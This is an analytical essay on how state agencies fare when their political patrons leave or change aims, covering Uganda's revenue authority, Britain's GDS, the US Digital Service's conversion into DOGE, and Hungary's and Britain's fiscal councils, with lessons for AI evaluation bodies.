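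| Period | Head of the URA | Relations with Museveni | Tax revenue as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–97 | Edward Larbi Siaw | Had political support | Rose from 6.8% to 11.3% |
| 1997–2004 | Elly Rwakakooko, then Annebrit Aslund | Rwakakooko was well connected; Aslund had no backing | Dipped, then returned to 11.3% |
| 2004–14 | Allen Kagina | Close | About 13% for most of the period |
| From 2014 | Doris Akol | Distant | Rose from about 13% to 14% by 2018 |

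Aslund, a foreign expert, held the post for three years. A former employee said Aslund lost it because she followed the rules, and large taxpayers complained to Museveni that she was killing their businesses.

Kagina, her successor, dismissed the entire staff in 2004 and rehired selectively. The URA shrank from 2,100 people to 1,500, many of them recruited from the private sector. Her closeness to Museveni also helped her remove employees whose political connections had made them "untouchable". When the finance ministry refused to raise her staff's pay, she appealed to the president's office and got the money.

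Many Ugandans regard Kagina's decade as the URA's best. By her own account, collections grew by 317% between 2004 and 2012. But the economy and prices were also growing, and revenue barely changed as a share of GDP. Hickey attributes this to Museveni supporting the agency while weakening the tax system. Elections had become more competitive, and he needed the goodwill of voters and wealthy supporters. The government kept granting exemptions, which by one estimate came to cost about 5% of GDP, more than the URA's whole gain between 1991 and 1997. Some of Museveni's rich supporters also used Kagina's closeness to him to negotiate lower taxes.

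Interviewees described Akol as technically able but lacking Kagina's access to the president. The URA's training budget fell sharply, and in 2018 the cabinet blocked her request for bank records that would have identified people who were not paying tax. Akol later lost her job, in part for failing to control corruption, according to the Daily Monitor's *Top URA staff, army officers loot billions*.

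Even so, revenue rose slightly relative to GDP under Akol. Hickey cites experts who credit Kagina's earlier reforms and some hurried tax measures. They may be right, but crediting a weak head's good results to her predecessor makes it hard to test whether results depend on a president's support. The Ugandan record supports the narrower claim that the president's support for the agency did little for revenue unless he also supported the taxes.

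### Why the exemptions attracted interference

The two histories suggest how an agency's exemptions can first strengthen it and later make it a target:

1. The agency can pay well and dismiss people, so able candidates apply, and employees have more to lose if someone catches them taking a bribe.
2. Higher pay also makes each post a more valuable gift. A politician gains more by placing a supporter in the agency, and there are no civil service recruitment rules in the way.
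3. Better collection hurts wealthy taxpayers, who ask politicians for relief.
4. As long as the patron wants revenue more than he wants to do favours, he turns these requests down. Few others have both the power and a reason to do so.
5. When the patron needs votes or allies, he stops refusing. Supporters may then get jobs or tax exemptions, and officials may use confidential files against opponents.

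The evidence for the second step is stronger in Uganda, where Kagina found politically protected staff to remove. In Peru, the damage came mainly through tax policy and the misuse of data, and there is little sign that Fujimori filled SUNAT with supporters.

Research on corruption gives another reason to doubt that good pay is enough. *Autonomy, incentives and patronage* (Fjeldstad, Kolstad and Lange, 2003) questioned whether the model suited Tanzania and Uganda, where qualified tax officers and auditors were scarce and politicians, officials and businesspeople belonged to the same networks of favours. *Corruption in Tax Administration* (Fjeldstad, 2005) found that in the URA these networks ran through kinship and home communities. An officer who refuses to help a relative may lose support that a salary cannot replace. Dismissing officers can also backfire. Many of those Tanzania dismissed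 went to work for private companies as tax experts, which seems to have strengthened the corrupt networks.

In both countries, the finance ministry became a rival of the agency that raised its money. SUNAT had risen to almost the same rank as Peru's ministry, which grew jealous and tried to regain control of it. In Uganda, most of the ministry's high-ranking tax officials left for the URA in 1991, and the agency took over some of the ministry's policy work. An agency on bad terms with its parent ministry depends even more on the president for protection.

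Both agencies had a basis in statute, which helps to explain why they survived these conflicts as institutions. But this did not secure the URA's pay premium or keep SUNAT's files away from politicians. Protection could also fail while a patron was still in office. Museveni was president throughout the URA's rise and decline, but his priorities changed.

### What happened across Africa

Early case studies from around the world estimated the gain from these agencies at 4 to 10% of tax revenue. Taliercio (2004), in *Designing performance*, compared Kenya, Mexico, Peru, South Africa, Uganda and Venezuela, and found that agencies with more autonomy tended to perform better. But all six countries had adopted the model, so the comparison could not show how they would have done without it.

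Dom (2017), in *Semi-Autonomous Revenue Authorities in Sub-Saharan Africa*, compared countries with and without such an agency, using data from 1980 to 2012 on 46 countries, 17 of which had adopted the model. Dom counted only agencies that collected both taxes and customs duties, and dated each reform from when the agency opened instead of when the law passed. He left out Zimbabwe, where an economic crisis struck almost immediately after the reform and revenue collapsed; including it would have made the model look worse.

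Dom first reproduced an earlier study's method, which compared each country's revenue before and after the reform, allowing for changes common to all countries in a given year. He then allowed for each country's existing trend and for unusual revenue in the five years before the reform. The estimated gains, in percentage points of GDP, mostly vanished:

| Years after the agency opened | Earlier method | With trends and pre-reform years |
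|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | +1.7 | 0.0 |
| 3–5 | +2.7 | +0.8 |
| 6–10 | +2.3 | +0.3 |
| More than 10 | +1.0 | −0.9 |

None of the estimates in the last column is statistically distinguishable from zero. The earlier method went wrong because tax revenue tended to dip a few years before a country adopted the model. Dom thinks the fall in revenue most likely prompted governments to reform. Some of the lost revenue would have come back without the reform, but in a simple before-and-after comparison that recovery looks like an effect of the new agency. Peru fits this pattern well, since Fujimori's reform began months after revenue fell to 4.9% of GDP.

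Dom's main model deals with the dip by including the previous year's revenue:

*yₜ = βdₜ + γyₜ₋₁ + country effect + year effect + country trend + error*

*y* is the logarithm of tax revenue as a share of GDP, and *d* is 1 if the agency is operating and 0 if not. The coefficient β is the approximate proportional change in revenue associated with having an agency, controlling for last year's revenue. Dom estimated it at 0.003, or 0.3%, with a standard error of 2.5%.

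That result is less decisive than it looks because about two-thirds of any gain carries over into the next year (γ was 0.68), so a small yearly effect builds up to roughly three times its size. The estimates are therefore compatible with a long-run effect anywhere from a fall of about 13% to a rise of about 18%. That range includes the gains of 4 to 10% in the early case studies, but it makes it very unlikely that the typical agency raised revenue by anything like the two-thirds that Uganda recorded between 1991 and 1997.

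Other methods gave similar results. One produced a gain of about 8%, but it was only marginally significant and left out the country trends. Because Britain promoted these agencies and France did not, countries that received more of their aid from Britain were more likely to adopt one for reasons unrelated to their revenue. Dom used this difference to estimate the agencies' effect, and the estimates were negative but again indistinguishable from zero. There was some evidence that the agencies shifted revenue from customs duties towards taxes on goods and services, a shift that many aid donors wanted. Dom also found no consistent effect on corruption, but his ratings covered the whole public sector or government and could easily miss an improvement in one agency.

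### The defenders' case, and Peru's cities

Defenders can reply that an average hides the successes. Dom acknowledges that he did not explore in depth how the effect varied between countries, and his main test does not distinguish agencies with real independence from those that have it only on paper. Taliercio's finding that greater autonomy is associated with better performance could therefore be true even if the average agency achieved nothing. Governments also had other aims, such as starting a wider reform of tax administration, and the results may not show up in revenue for years.

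Peru's municipalities, some of which set up their own semi-autonomous tax agencies, provide better evidence for the model. Comparing municipalities is fairer than comparing countries because they share a national government and legal system. *Tax collection in developing countries* (von Haldenwang, von Schiller and Garcia, 2014) found that municipalities with these agencies collected more between 1998 and 2011 than those with ordinary tax offices. A later evaluation, *Evaluación de los Servicios de Administración Tributaria SAT de Perú* (2022), concluded that the agencies also cost less to run relative to what they collected and reduced political pressure in election years.

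Municipalities chose whether to adopt the model, so the better-run ones may have been more likely to adopt it. The 2014 study also used a method similar to the one Dom criticised, though revenue may not have dipped before these local reforms. The results still suggest that the model can work in some settings, and that Dom's average should not be used to judge every agency.

Von Haldenwang (2010), in *Taxation, Fiscal Decentralisation and Legitimacy*, warned that a weak local government might be unable to monitor and control the agency it had created. Uganda had a similar problem at the national level. The finance ministry was responsible for overseeing the URA, but the ministry's tax policy department never had enough staff, partly because many of its best people had left for the URA.

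## What became of the British and American digital services when their patrons left

Peru and Uganda set up their tax agencies by law, and both agencies outlasted their presidents' interest in them. Britain's Government Digital Service (GDS), founded in 2011, and the US Digital Service (USDS), founded in 2014, were created without such laws. Both services brought software engineers and designers into governments that had long paid outside companies to build their technology. GDS lost its patron in 2015 and gradually lost control over other departments. USDS continued for eight years after its first patron's presidency ended, until a new president changed its name and purpose on his first day in office.

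### The authority GDS borrowed from Francis Maude

By 2009 the British government was spending more than £16 billion a year on information technology, and several large projects had failed in public. In *Digital government units*, Clarke (2020) compared the first six such units and explained the problems that preceded them. Departments lacked the expertise to judge what they were buying, a few large suppliers held long contracts, and different departments bought separate systems for the same task.

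Francis Maude was minister for the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the others, from 2010 to 2015. GDS grew out of the Cabinet Office team behind an earlier government website. Its first executive director, Mike Bracken, had led The Guardian's move to digital publishing. The Vaccine Taskforce and Poupatempo mainly needed exemptions from controls that applied to everyone else, while GDS also gained a say over technology spending and hiring across government because Maude backed it.

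GDS used this power to enforce standards. A department building an online service had to pass a GDS assessment, which required, among other things, a public dashboard showing user satisfaction, cost per transaction, completion rate and the share of people using the online version. A department that ignored the standards risked losing its project's funding.

A refusal by GDS could anger a cabinet minister, and a team of engineers was unlikely to win the argument without a minister on its side. In the early days, GDS officials therefore worried that the unit would disappear if the government lost the next election, or even if a reshuffle moved Maude.

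The departments had a reasonable objection as well as a territorial one. Their ministers answered to Parliament, but it became less clear who should answer for a failed service once GDS could set its standards and block spending on it.

### The savings GDS claimed and what auditors found

GDS claimed to have saved the government £1.7 billion in 2014, about 30 times its annual budget of £58 million. Savings from preventing bad projects are hard to verify because they depend on what departments would otherwise have spent.

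In 2012 the government chose 25 heavily used services, called exemplars, for the Government Digital Service (GDS) to help rebuild by March 2015. By the deadline, 15 were live and another five were open to the public as trials, according to Computer Weekly's *Can GDS avoid becoming just another Whitehall silo?* But a new web page can leave the old process behind it unchanged, and GDS's own review found that only eight of these 20 services were integrated. GDS also estimated that 12 of the 25 would repay their development costs within ten years and that ten would not.

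Computer Weekly had asked for that review under freedom of information law, and the Cabinet Office refused to release it. Some of its findings became public only when the National Audit Office published *Digital Transformation in Government* in March 2017. In this case, the audit was a more effective check than freedom of information law.

The auditors concluded that GDS had successfully reshaped the government's approach to technology, but not enough to let the government cut costs further while still meeting people's needs. They also criticized Verify, GDS's system for proving one's identity online. Departments were meant to share it instead of each building their own, but some could not adopt it easily and kept using other systems, which weakened the case for paying for it.

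These findings don't disprove the £1.7 billion figure, since GDS could have stopped many wasteful contracts while struggling to rebuild complicated services. But they suggest that its early successes, such as an award-winning government website, were among the easier parts of the job.

### GDS after 2015

GDS stayed open and well funded after Maude left in 2015. Its annual budget nearly doubled that year, and in 2017 it had £455 million to spend over four years, according to Public Finance's *Government Digital Service role unclear, says NAO* (2017). In 2015 David Cameron, then prime minister, called it one of the "great unsung triumphs" of the previous parliament.

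GDS lost people and authority. Several senior leaders, including Bracken, left from 2015 onwards. Press coverage collected by Besford shows that GDS had a new head, Kevin Cunnington, by September 2016, and that the government published its much-delayed digital strategy the following February. Meanwhile, there were repeated rumours that GDS would be dissolved, while departments challenged its control over their spending.

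By 2017 GDS was using that control more gently. It involved departments in reviewing each other's spending proposals, adapted its approach to their circumstances, and planned to train 3,000 civil servants a year in its methods. The National Audit Office approved of more consultation but wanted GDS to balance it with "robust assurance". It also warned that GDS might be trying to do too much, with unclear accountabilities.

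Resentment of GDS began while Maude was still in office, so his departure does not explain all of its later troubles. In 2013 a digital manager in another department said of the GDS team, "They think they're doing God's work", and complained that the team treated experienced colleagues as incompetent. Some observers thought these tensions drove GDS's leaders out. GDS was also moving on to harder projects, which needed more cooperation from departments than the website had. Maude's backing may have allowed GDS to put off building good relations with departments, leaving his successors to deal with the consequences.

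GDS's authority faded, but not permanently. In 2021 the government moved digital strategy, standards and spending controls to a separate Central Digital and Data Office, leaving GDS to run shared products such as the government website. In 2025 a later government merged that office back into an enlarged GDS, along with the Geospatial Commission and the Incubator for AI, a team that builds AI tools for government. UKAuthority, a trade publication, described the result as an old, familiar name with a wider focus.

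### The US Digital Service before 2025

Barack Obama's administration set up the United States Digital Service (USDS) in 2014 in response to the failure of HealthCare.gov, the website for his health insurance reform. Contractors received about $500 million for the site, which failed on the day it opened. The administration put USDS inside the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal spending and is part of the Executive Office of the President, the group of offices that work most closely with the president.

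USDS hired technologists for "tours of duty" of no more than four years. These short-term appointments fall outside the ordinary competitive hiring system, so USDS could recruit engineers who would not have waited through that process or wanted a civil service career. The whole staff would also turn over every few years, so whoever controlled hiring could quickly change the character of the unit.

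USDS had much less formal power than GDS. It worked on projects that agencies or the president's staff assigned to it, and it could not veto an agency's spending. Its web design standards were optional. Agencies could usually ignore its advice, so they had less reason to resist the unit.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reviewed USDS in 2016. It found that agencies were generally satisfied with USDS's help, but that USDS had not fully measured its own results. The administration had also not made clear how the digital teams that USDS supported inside agencies should work with the officials already in charge of technology.

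USDS had a sister unit, 18F, in the agency that manages federal buildings and purchasing. In 2017 the agency's inspector general criticised 18F for ignoring information security rules. Its co-founder Aaron Snow replied that the report was about compliance, not security, and that the rules added cost and delay without making anything safer. He may have been right about those rules, but letting a unit decide for itself which security rules matter requires a lot of trust in whoever runs it.

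When Donald Trump first became president in 2017, many people doubted that USDS could keep recruiting, because Obama's personal appeal had drawn in liberal technologists. But USDS survived Trump's first term and Joe Biden's presidency, so losing its patron did not lead directly to decline or takeover.

### The order of 20 January 2025

On the first day of his second term, Trump signed an executive order, *Establishing and Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency"* (2025). It renamed USDS the US DOGE Service, which let the unit keep its initials, and made four other changes:

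- The unit left OMB and became a separate part of the Executive Office, with an administrator who reported to the White House chief of staff.
- A temporary organisation inside the unit would pursue the president's "DOGE agenda" until 4 July 2026. Federal law lets the heads of such organisations appoint staff outside the ordinary hiring system.
- Every agency had to form a DOGE team of at least four people, typically including an engineer, a lawyer and a personnel specialist.
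- Agency heads had to give the unit "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records and computer systems, as far as the law allowed. The order overrode any earlier presidential orders and regulations that stood in the way, and told the unit to follow rigorous data protection standards.

The order described DOGE's purpose as modernising technology, which was close to the original mission. Further orders in January and February gave it a part in cutting staff on a large scale, reviewing regulations, and cancelling contracts, grants and leases.

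Trump inherited some of the means to do this from USDS, which already had a place in the Executive Office, short-term posts and a practice of working inside agencies. He added a government-wide right of access and a requirement for a DOGE team in every agency. Using an existing unit saved him time, because no statute defined USDS's purpose and he did not need Congress to create a new one.

Most of the old staff did not stay for the new mission. GAO's *DOGE* (2026) identified 127 employees with the title of digital services expert or consultant, only 20 of whom were still in their posts by mid-January 2026. Some of the 127 may have joined after the order. Nextgov/FCW's *The U.S. DOGE Service is still hiring* (2025) reported that the permanent and temporary parts of the unit still barely worked together in July 2025.

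Trump described Elon Musk in February 2025 as the leader of the effort, but the administration said Musk held no position in USDS. He was a senior White House adviser and a special government employee, a temporary appointee who may work up to 130 days a year and keep outside business interests. Amy Gleason became acting administrator of USDS on 18 February. Before then, an adviser named Steve Davis had exercised authority over hiring for the temporary organisation, and Trump's budget director later told Congress that Davis had led USDS.

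### The administration's case and its critics'

The administration presented DOGE as a way to make the bureaucracy more accountable. The White House's *Implementing The President's "Department of Government Efficiency" Workforce Optimization Initiative* (2025) promised to eliminate "waste, bloat, and insularity". The argument for this view is serious. Voters had elected a president who promised to cut the government, and civil servants who could block him would have answered to nobody for doing so. USDS was also part of the president's own office, and a president has no obligation to a predecessor to keep using a unit for its original purpose.

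As evidence of results, Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office, reported that 317,000 employees left the government in 2025 and about 68,000 joined, according to Fortune (2025). That exceeded Trump's goal of four departures for every new hire. The figures do not establish how many people left because of DOGE or whether their work was wasteful. Musk called DOGE "a little bit successful" in December 2025 and said he would not do it again, according to OPB's *The DOGE mindset is still central to the Trump administration's agenda* (2025).

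A fuller assessment may never appear. OMB confirmed in July 2026 that there would be no closing report on DOGE's savings or job cuts, according to WTOP News' *DOGE won't get a closing report detailing savings or workforce cuts* (2026). DOGE's website had gone offline the month before.

Critics worried most about access to data and conflicts of interest. In October 2026 federal judge Denise Cote ruled that the personnel office had illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE. She found that the government had not credibly explained why DOGE needed personal information to modernise the office, according to FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules* (2026). At the Treasury, GAO found that a member of the DOGE team had sent payment information to another agency's team without encrypting it or getting approval. GAO partly blamed the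 Treasury bureau that ran the payment systems for not putting all the necessary controls in place.

After questions about DOGE's activities at the National Labor Relations Board, which protects workers' bargaining rights, GAO's *National Labor Relations Board Detailees Did Not Access IT Systems* (2026) found that the staff on loan there between April and July 2025 had not accessed the board's IT systems.

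GAO had more trouble checking for conflicts of interest. It identified 206 people who had worked on DOGE from within the Executive Office up to January 2026, and asked that office and 25 agencies for these people's training records and financial disclosures. Nine agencies supplied information on 64 people. Of these, 49 had completed ethics training, 38 had filed disclosures and 18 had completed training in keeping records. Some of the others may have completed the training or filed disclosures at another agency, so the gaps don't prove that anyone broke the rules. Ten other agencies and the Executive Office did not supply the information, and the Executive Office also ignored requests for interviews.

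Oversight of DOGE fell short of accountability as Bovens defines it. GAO was a forum with the standing to ask questions, but those it questioned could decline to answer without any immediate consequence. The courts could impose consequences, but Cote's ruling came 21 months after the order that created DOGE.

### Whether the public can see DOGE's records

The American Freedom of Information Act applies to agencies, a term Congress extended in 1974 to cover bodies in the Executive Office of the President. The Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that the term does not include units whose sole function is to advise and assist the president, so courts ask whether a unit has "substantial independent authority".

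The old Digital Service was part of OMB, which accepts that it has to answer at least some requests for records under the Freedom of Information Act. The January order moved the unit out of OMB, which made it possible to argue that the act no longer applied to it. The administration also maintains that the unit's files are presidential records, which fall under a separate law that largely lets the president decide how to manage them while he is in office.

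Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group, requested DOGE's communications four days after the order and sued when it did not get them.

| Date | Step in the case |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | CREW sues USDS and OMB |
| 10 March 2025 | Judge Christopher Cooper finds that USDS is probably subject to the act and tells it to process the request quickly |
| 15 April 2025 | Cooper orders USDS to give CREW information about how it operates, and allows CREW to question Gleason under oath |
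| 6 June 2025 | The Supreme Court suspends that order and sends the case back, with three justices dissenting |
| 14 July 2025 | The appeals court narrows the order but lets most of it stand |
| March 2026 | The administration appeals to the Supreme Court again |
| 13 October 2026 | The Supreme Court agrees to hear the case |

Cooper gave three reasons for his March ruling, according to FedScoop's *Supreme Court to decide if DOGE records will stay hidden* (2026). The executive orders appeared to give USDS substantial authority, Trump and Musk had talked as though it had that authority, and it had exercised power over much of the government.

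The administration replies in the Department of Justice's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) that USDS only makes recommendations. Agency heads decide whether to follow them, and the DOGE teams report to those agency heads. On this view, USDS is still an adviser even if agencies usually take its advice. The Supreme Court accepted part of this argument in June 2025, when it held that a unit's status cannot depend on its "ability to persuade".

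The two sides also disagree about whether CREW should get internal documents to show that USDS gave orders as well as advice. The administration objects that CREW would then receive much of what it originally requested before any court had decided it was entitled to it. Both sides have a point, because a president can keep a powerful unit's files closed by describing it as advisory if courts look only at the formal orders, but anyone could use a lawsuit to get at the files of the president's real advisers if courts allow broad searches.

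No court has made a final ruling on whether the act applies to USDS. The Supreme Court will probably decide the case by the summer of 2027, about a year after the end of the temporary organisation. But the questions the administration put to the court concern how much information CREW can demand at this stage, so the justices could answer them without settling whether DOGE's records are open to the public.

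### What happened after Musk left

Musk and Davis left in May 2025, Musk after legal setbacks and clashes with members of Trump's cabinet. USDS did not shrink immediately. It was still recruiting that summer, and the White House requested $45 million for it, including money for 150 staff.

In November Kupor told Reuters that DOGE "doesn't exist" any more. He then clarified that it no longer had "centralized leadership" but that its principles survived, according to Washington Technology's *DOGE no longer has 'centralized leadership' under White House tech team* (2025). USDS insisted that nothing had changed. The government's chief information officer gave the most informative account, saying that DOGE's workers were now inside the agencies and reported to agency leaders.

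Chase Ausley, one of three directors at USDS, said in April 2026 that the service had about 90 employees and was growing, according to FedScoop's *US DOGE Service is alive and growing, organization official says* (2026). Asked whether it still worked on cutting jobs and contracts, he said it was "really just focused on driving technology strategies for agencies". His own project aimed to make patients' health records easier to share, work that would have fit in at the old Digital Service.

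The temporary organisation reached its end date on 4 July 2026. The order did not close USDS, but Trump's proposed budget contained no money for DOGE. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), many of DOGE's remaining people had moved to the National Design Studio, a newer White House unit that redesigns government websites. In October dozens of Musk's former allies were still working in various agencies. USDS enters 2027 under its new name, doing work similar to what it did before, and its budget is uncertain.

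### Fading and being taken over

GDS faded because its main asset was a veto over other departments, and someone has to defend a veto every time it is challenged. After Maude left, the departments gradually won back some of their freedom without anyone having to close GDS or change its purpose.

USDS had less authority to lose. It had a place in the president's office, a quick way to hire people, and staff who already worked inside agencies. These are useful to almost any president, who could use them to cut the government as easily as to fix its websites. In 2025, new leaders took over the position and the hiring powers almost intact, but most of the staff and the original aims were lost.

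The central office then lost some influence when Musk left, as usually happens when a patron leaves. Cabinet members took back control of the people in their agencies, and the office returned to technology projects. This happened while Trump was still president, much as Uganda's tax agency lost influence while Museveni remained in power.

The difference between the two countries may be due as much to the patrons' successors as to the units themselves. The ministers who followed Maude came from the same party and had no very different use for GDS. If one of them had wanted to cancel projects across the government, control over technology spending would have been a powerful tool. Two cases are too few to separate the effect of a unit's design from the effect of its inheritors' intentions.

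The distinction between fading and takeover still matters because the remedies differ and can conflict. A guaranteed budget and strong exemptions help prevent a unit from fading, but they also make it a more attractive target for takeover. A statute that defines the unit's purpose and limits who can use its data gives only partial protection against takeover, as the misuse of confidential tax files in Peru showed. An AI evaluation body could face both dangers. Developers might stop cooperating with it once its patron left, and its confidential knowledge of their models would be valuable to a successor with other plans.

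### Whether the two cases are typical

Clarke compared six digital units: GDS, USDS, 18F, the national units in Australia and Canada, and Ontario's provincial unit. She used public documents from 2011 to 2017 and interviews with five GDS officials. GDS and the Australian unit could impose standards on departments, while the other four mainly offered help. GDS and USDS are therefore reasonable examples of the two main designs.

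Clarke expected such units to be fragile, threatened by departments that resented losing control, technology companies that had lost contracts and lobbied against the units, new governments looking for savings, and political leaders whom technologists would not want to work for. All of these threats would weaken or close a unit rather than turn it to a different purpose, which suggests that people who studied these units before 2025 did not regard takeover as a serious risk.

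The closure of 18F fits the older expectation. The second Trump administration closed it in March 2025, a few weeks after taking over USDS. It may have treated the two units differently because 18F belonged to an agency and depended on fees from the departments that hired it, so 18F offered a president much less than USDS did. But Clarke's evidence ends in 2017, when the Canadian and Ontario units were just starting, so it cannot show how often units are taken over or abolished.

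A government may not need a separate unit at all. In her comparison, Estonia and New Zealand became leaders in digital government using similar methods but without such a unit. In New Zealand, deputy chief executives from nine agencies coordinated the work. The country's chief technology officer argued that this had allowed faster and more sustainable progress than centralising power and spending. He was defending his own system, but no single departure can leave a committee of nine agencies without a patron.

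## Budget watchdogs in Hungary and Britain, whose only power is to publish

The Government Digital Service lost influence as it lost control over other departments' spending, a power that fiscal councils usually never have. A fiscal council is an official body that assesses a government's budget plans, usually before the legislature votes on them, and publishes its findings. Its economists forecast growth, tax revenue and borrowing, and many councils also estimate the cost of new policies or check whether the government is keeping to its own limits on deficits and debt. *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils* (Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) counted 54 councils at the end of 2024, more than twice as many as in 2010.

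Most fiscal councils cannot block a budget. Kopits (2011), in *Independent Fiscal Institutions*, argues that an elected government can let unelected experts set interest rates, because the experts only have to keep prices stable, but not taxes and spending, which involve choices about who pays and who benefits. A council without a veto therefore has to influence budgets through other people. Beetsma and Debrun, in *Fiscal Councils*, model a council that has no direct power but still reduces excessive borrowing by helping voters judge whether a budget is sound.

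Like a fiscal council, a body that tests AI models produces assessments, depends on others for information, and can embarrass the government that funds it. The main difference is that a fiscal council examines its own government, while an AI evaluation body examines companies. A company can refuse to share its next model, but it cannot cut the testers' budget or dismiss their director. A government can withhold information from its fiscal council and also cut its budget or dismiss its director, which makes fiscal councils a hard test of whether legal protections work. Fiscal councils also depend more on publicity than AI testers do, since a company may fix a fault that testers report privately. Even so, when the American centre stopped publishing assessments, it removed the pressure that comes from informing the public.

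### The Hungarian council's two years

Hungary's budget deficit reached nearly 10% of GDP in 2006, the highest in the European Union. Governments had spent heavily around elections, published optimistic forecasts and delayed reporting the losses of state-owned companies. In October 2008 investors stopped buying the country's debt, and the government had to borrow from the International Monetary Fund and the EU. The following month Parliament passed the Fiscal Responsibility Law, which set limits on spending and debt and created a three-member Fiscal Council with its own staff.

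Some of those involved had wanted the council to be able to reject an unrealistic budget, which Parliament could then have passed only with a two-thirds majority. The final law gave it no such power, but it protected the council in several other ways:

- Members served a single nine-year term, longer than two parliaments, and could not have held political office or been active in a party in the previous four years.
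- Parliament could remove them only for cause.
- Public bodies had to supply any data the council needed within two weeks, even if it was confidential.

Fidesz, then the main opposition party, did not support the law. But in February 2009 Parliament elected the three members unanimously, which was rare in Hungarian politics. The chair was György Kopits, an economist who had helped set interest rates at the central bank. His 2011 article is the fullest account of what followed.

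The council published its first forecast that August, six months after the vote, while it was still short of staff. During the debate on the 2010 budget, its economists picked out about 300 of the 1,400 amendments members of Parliament had proposed and estimated the cost of each within three days. Most of the 300 broke the rule that a new measure must not add to the deficit. The Socialist government ignored some of the council's objections to the budget, but after the council protested, it dropped a plan to stop reporting the losses of state-owned companies.

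Fidesz won a two-thirds majority in the 2010 election, and Viktor Orbán became prime minister. In August the council reported on the 2010 budget, which he had inherited. It expected an overrun of about 70 billion forints but thought the government could still meet its deficit target of 3.8% of GDP with strict control, according to D&T's *Fiscal Council* (2010).

The council was more critical of the new government's first full budget, for 2011. It complained in November that the draft did not explain how the government had derived its main figures from its economic assumptions, according to D&T's *Fiscal Council says 2011 budget lacks transparency* (2010). It also thought the forecasts for later years were far too optimistic, because they overestimated how much a new flat income tax would boost the economy. Even so, the council predicted that the deficit would fall to 3.7% of GDP.

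A Fidesz member of Parliament then proposed cutting the council's funding to a small fraction of what it had requested, and the government followed with a plan to disband the council's entire staff. More than 700 Hungarian academics and public figures signed a petition against the plan, and the heads of the British, Dutch and Swedish fiscal councils wrote a joint letter of protest. In December Parliament withdrew all the funding and dismissed the members, 22 months after their election, according to The Orange Files' *The Budget Council*.

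Hungary still had a Fiscal Council, but it now consisted of an unpaid, part-time chair, the governor of the central bank and the head of the State Audit Office. With no staff, it could at first give only a broad opinion on the budget and recommend that Parliament pass or reject it. The government said it made the changes to save money, which could explain the loss of the staff but not the choice of a new chair who, according to Kopits, had close ties to Fidesz.

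Since a new constitution took effect in 2012, Parliament has needed the replacement council's consent to adopt a budget, so the council can block one that breaks the constitution's debt rule. Kopits's council never had this veto, but it did have a team of economists who checked the government's figures, which the replacement did not get.

### Why the legal protections did not hold

The nine-year terms and the rule on dismissal protected members only as long as the government left the law unchanged. A simple majority could amend the law, and Fidesz had enough votes to change the constitution too, so writing the council into the constitution would probably not have saved it.

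Fidesz had also replaced some of the people who might have objected. Under the 2008 law, the president of the republic, the central bank governor and the head of the State Audit Office nominated the council's members. By the end of 2010, Fidesz had filled the presidency and the top post at the audit office with its own members of Parliament. When the Constitutional Court struck down a tax on severance pay, Parliament promptly reduced the court's power over fiscal matters.

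The council's right to information had been weak from the start. The government was slow to supply the figures it needed to check the debt limit, and the council could do little except complain in public.

Orbán's government also tried to remove the governor of the central bank, but failed after the European Central Bank objected that this would violate the Maastricht Treaty. The government had the same majority in both cases, which suggests that the governor was protected by a rule Hungary could not change alone. Kopits thinks that probably only a similar European standard could have saved his council. He is not a neutral source, but the contrast with the central bank supports his view.

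The council also had little time to win public trust. Kopits argues that a watchdog needs to work through at least two electoral cycles, preferably under governments of different parties, before people accept that it is impartial. The US Congressional Budget Office, founded in 1975, earned its reputation only after it had criticised both Republican and Democratic administrations. Hungary's council had annoyed both the Socialists and Fidesz, but only for about a year.

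Governments rarely abolish budget watchdogs. Those in Canada and Sweden also cut or threatened to cut their councils' funding, and the Canadian government withheld data, but both councils survived. The closest parallel is Venezuela, where President Hugo Chávez closed a three-year-old congressional budget office in 2000.

Orbán lost power in 2026. His successor, Péter Magyar, also has a majority large enough to change the constitution, according to OSW's *Magyar's first 100 days in office* (2026). In September his finance minister set up a working group to review public finance rules, including the structure of the Fiscal Council, and report by 30 November (Portfolio, *Döntött a kormány*, 2026). In October, Székely's *Nem talált kivetnivalót a Magyar-kormány első költségvetésében a Költségvetési Tanács* (2026) reported that the existing council had found nothing to object to in Magyar's first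 budget.

### Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility

In December 2009, 14 members of the House of Commons Treasury Committee visited Kopits's council in Budapest. Britain set up its own, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the following year, and put it on a statutory footing in March 2011, three months after Hungary dismantled the model they had gone to see. On paper the two were much alike:

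| | Hungary's Fiscal Council, 2008 law | Britain's OBR, 2011 act |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the three leaders | Parliament elected them by simple majority | The chancellor appoints them with the Treasury Committee's consent |
| Dismissing them | Parliament, by simple majority and for cause | The chancellor, with the committee's consent |
| Information | Any data it needed, within two weeks | All government information it reasonably needs, plus explanations |
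| Forecasts | Its own, for comparison with the government's | The official forecasts that the government uses |
| Abolition | An ordinary act of Parliament | An ordinary act of Parliament |

George Osborne, the chancellor who created the OBR, gave the Treasury Committee its veto because he wanted "absolutely no doubt" about the body's independence, according to the committee's *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026). The *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011* gives the OBR a right to all information held by ministers and departments, and lets it demand help in understanding that information. An AI evaluation body that relies on voluntary access has no such right over the companies it tests.

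The OBR's forecasting role may protect it more than the veto does. The OBR took over the official forecasts from the Treasury, so a chancellor who closed it would have to find someone else to produce them before the next budget. Hungary's government already had its own forecasts and could manage without the council's. Apart from the OBR, only the Belgian and Dutch councils produce their government's official forecasts.

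This arrangement also gives the OBR more influence than its formal powers suggest. A small change in its forecast can decide whether a chancellor appears to be meeting the fiscal rules, and its forecasts are often wrong. In a July 2025 review, it found that its forecasts made two and five years ahead had significantly underestimated government borrowing for 2023-24. Critics have a point when they object to unelected economists having this much influence, but the Treasury writes the fiscal rules, and successive chancellors have changed them. Chancellors can also depend less on any single forecast by leaving more room for error.

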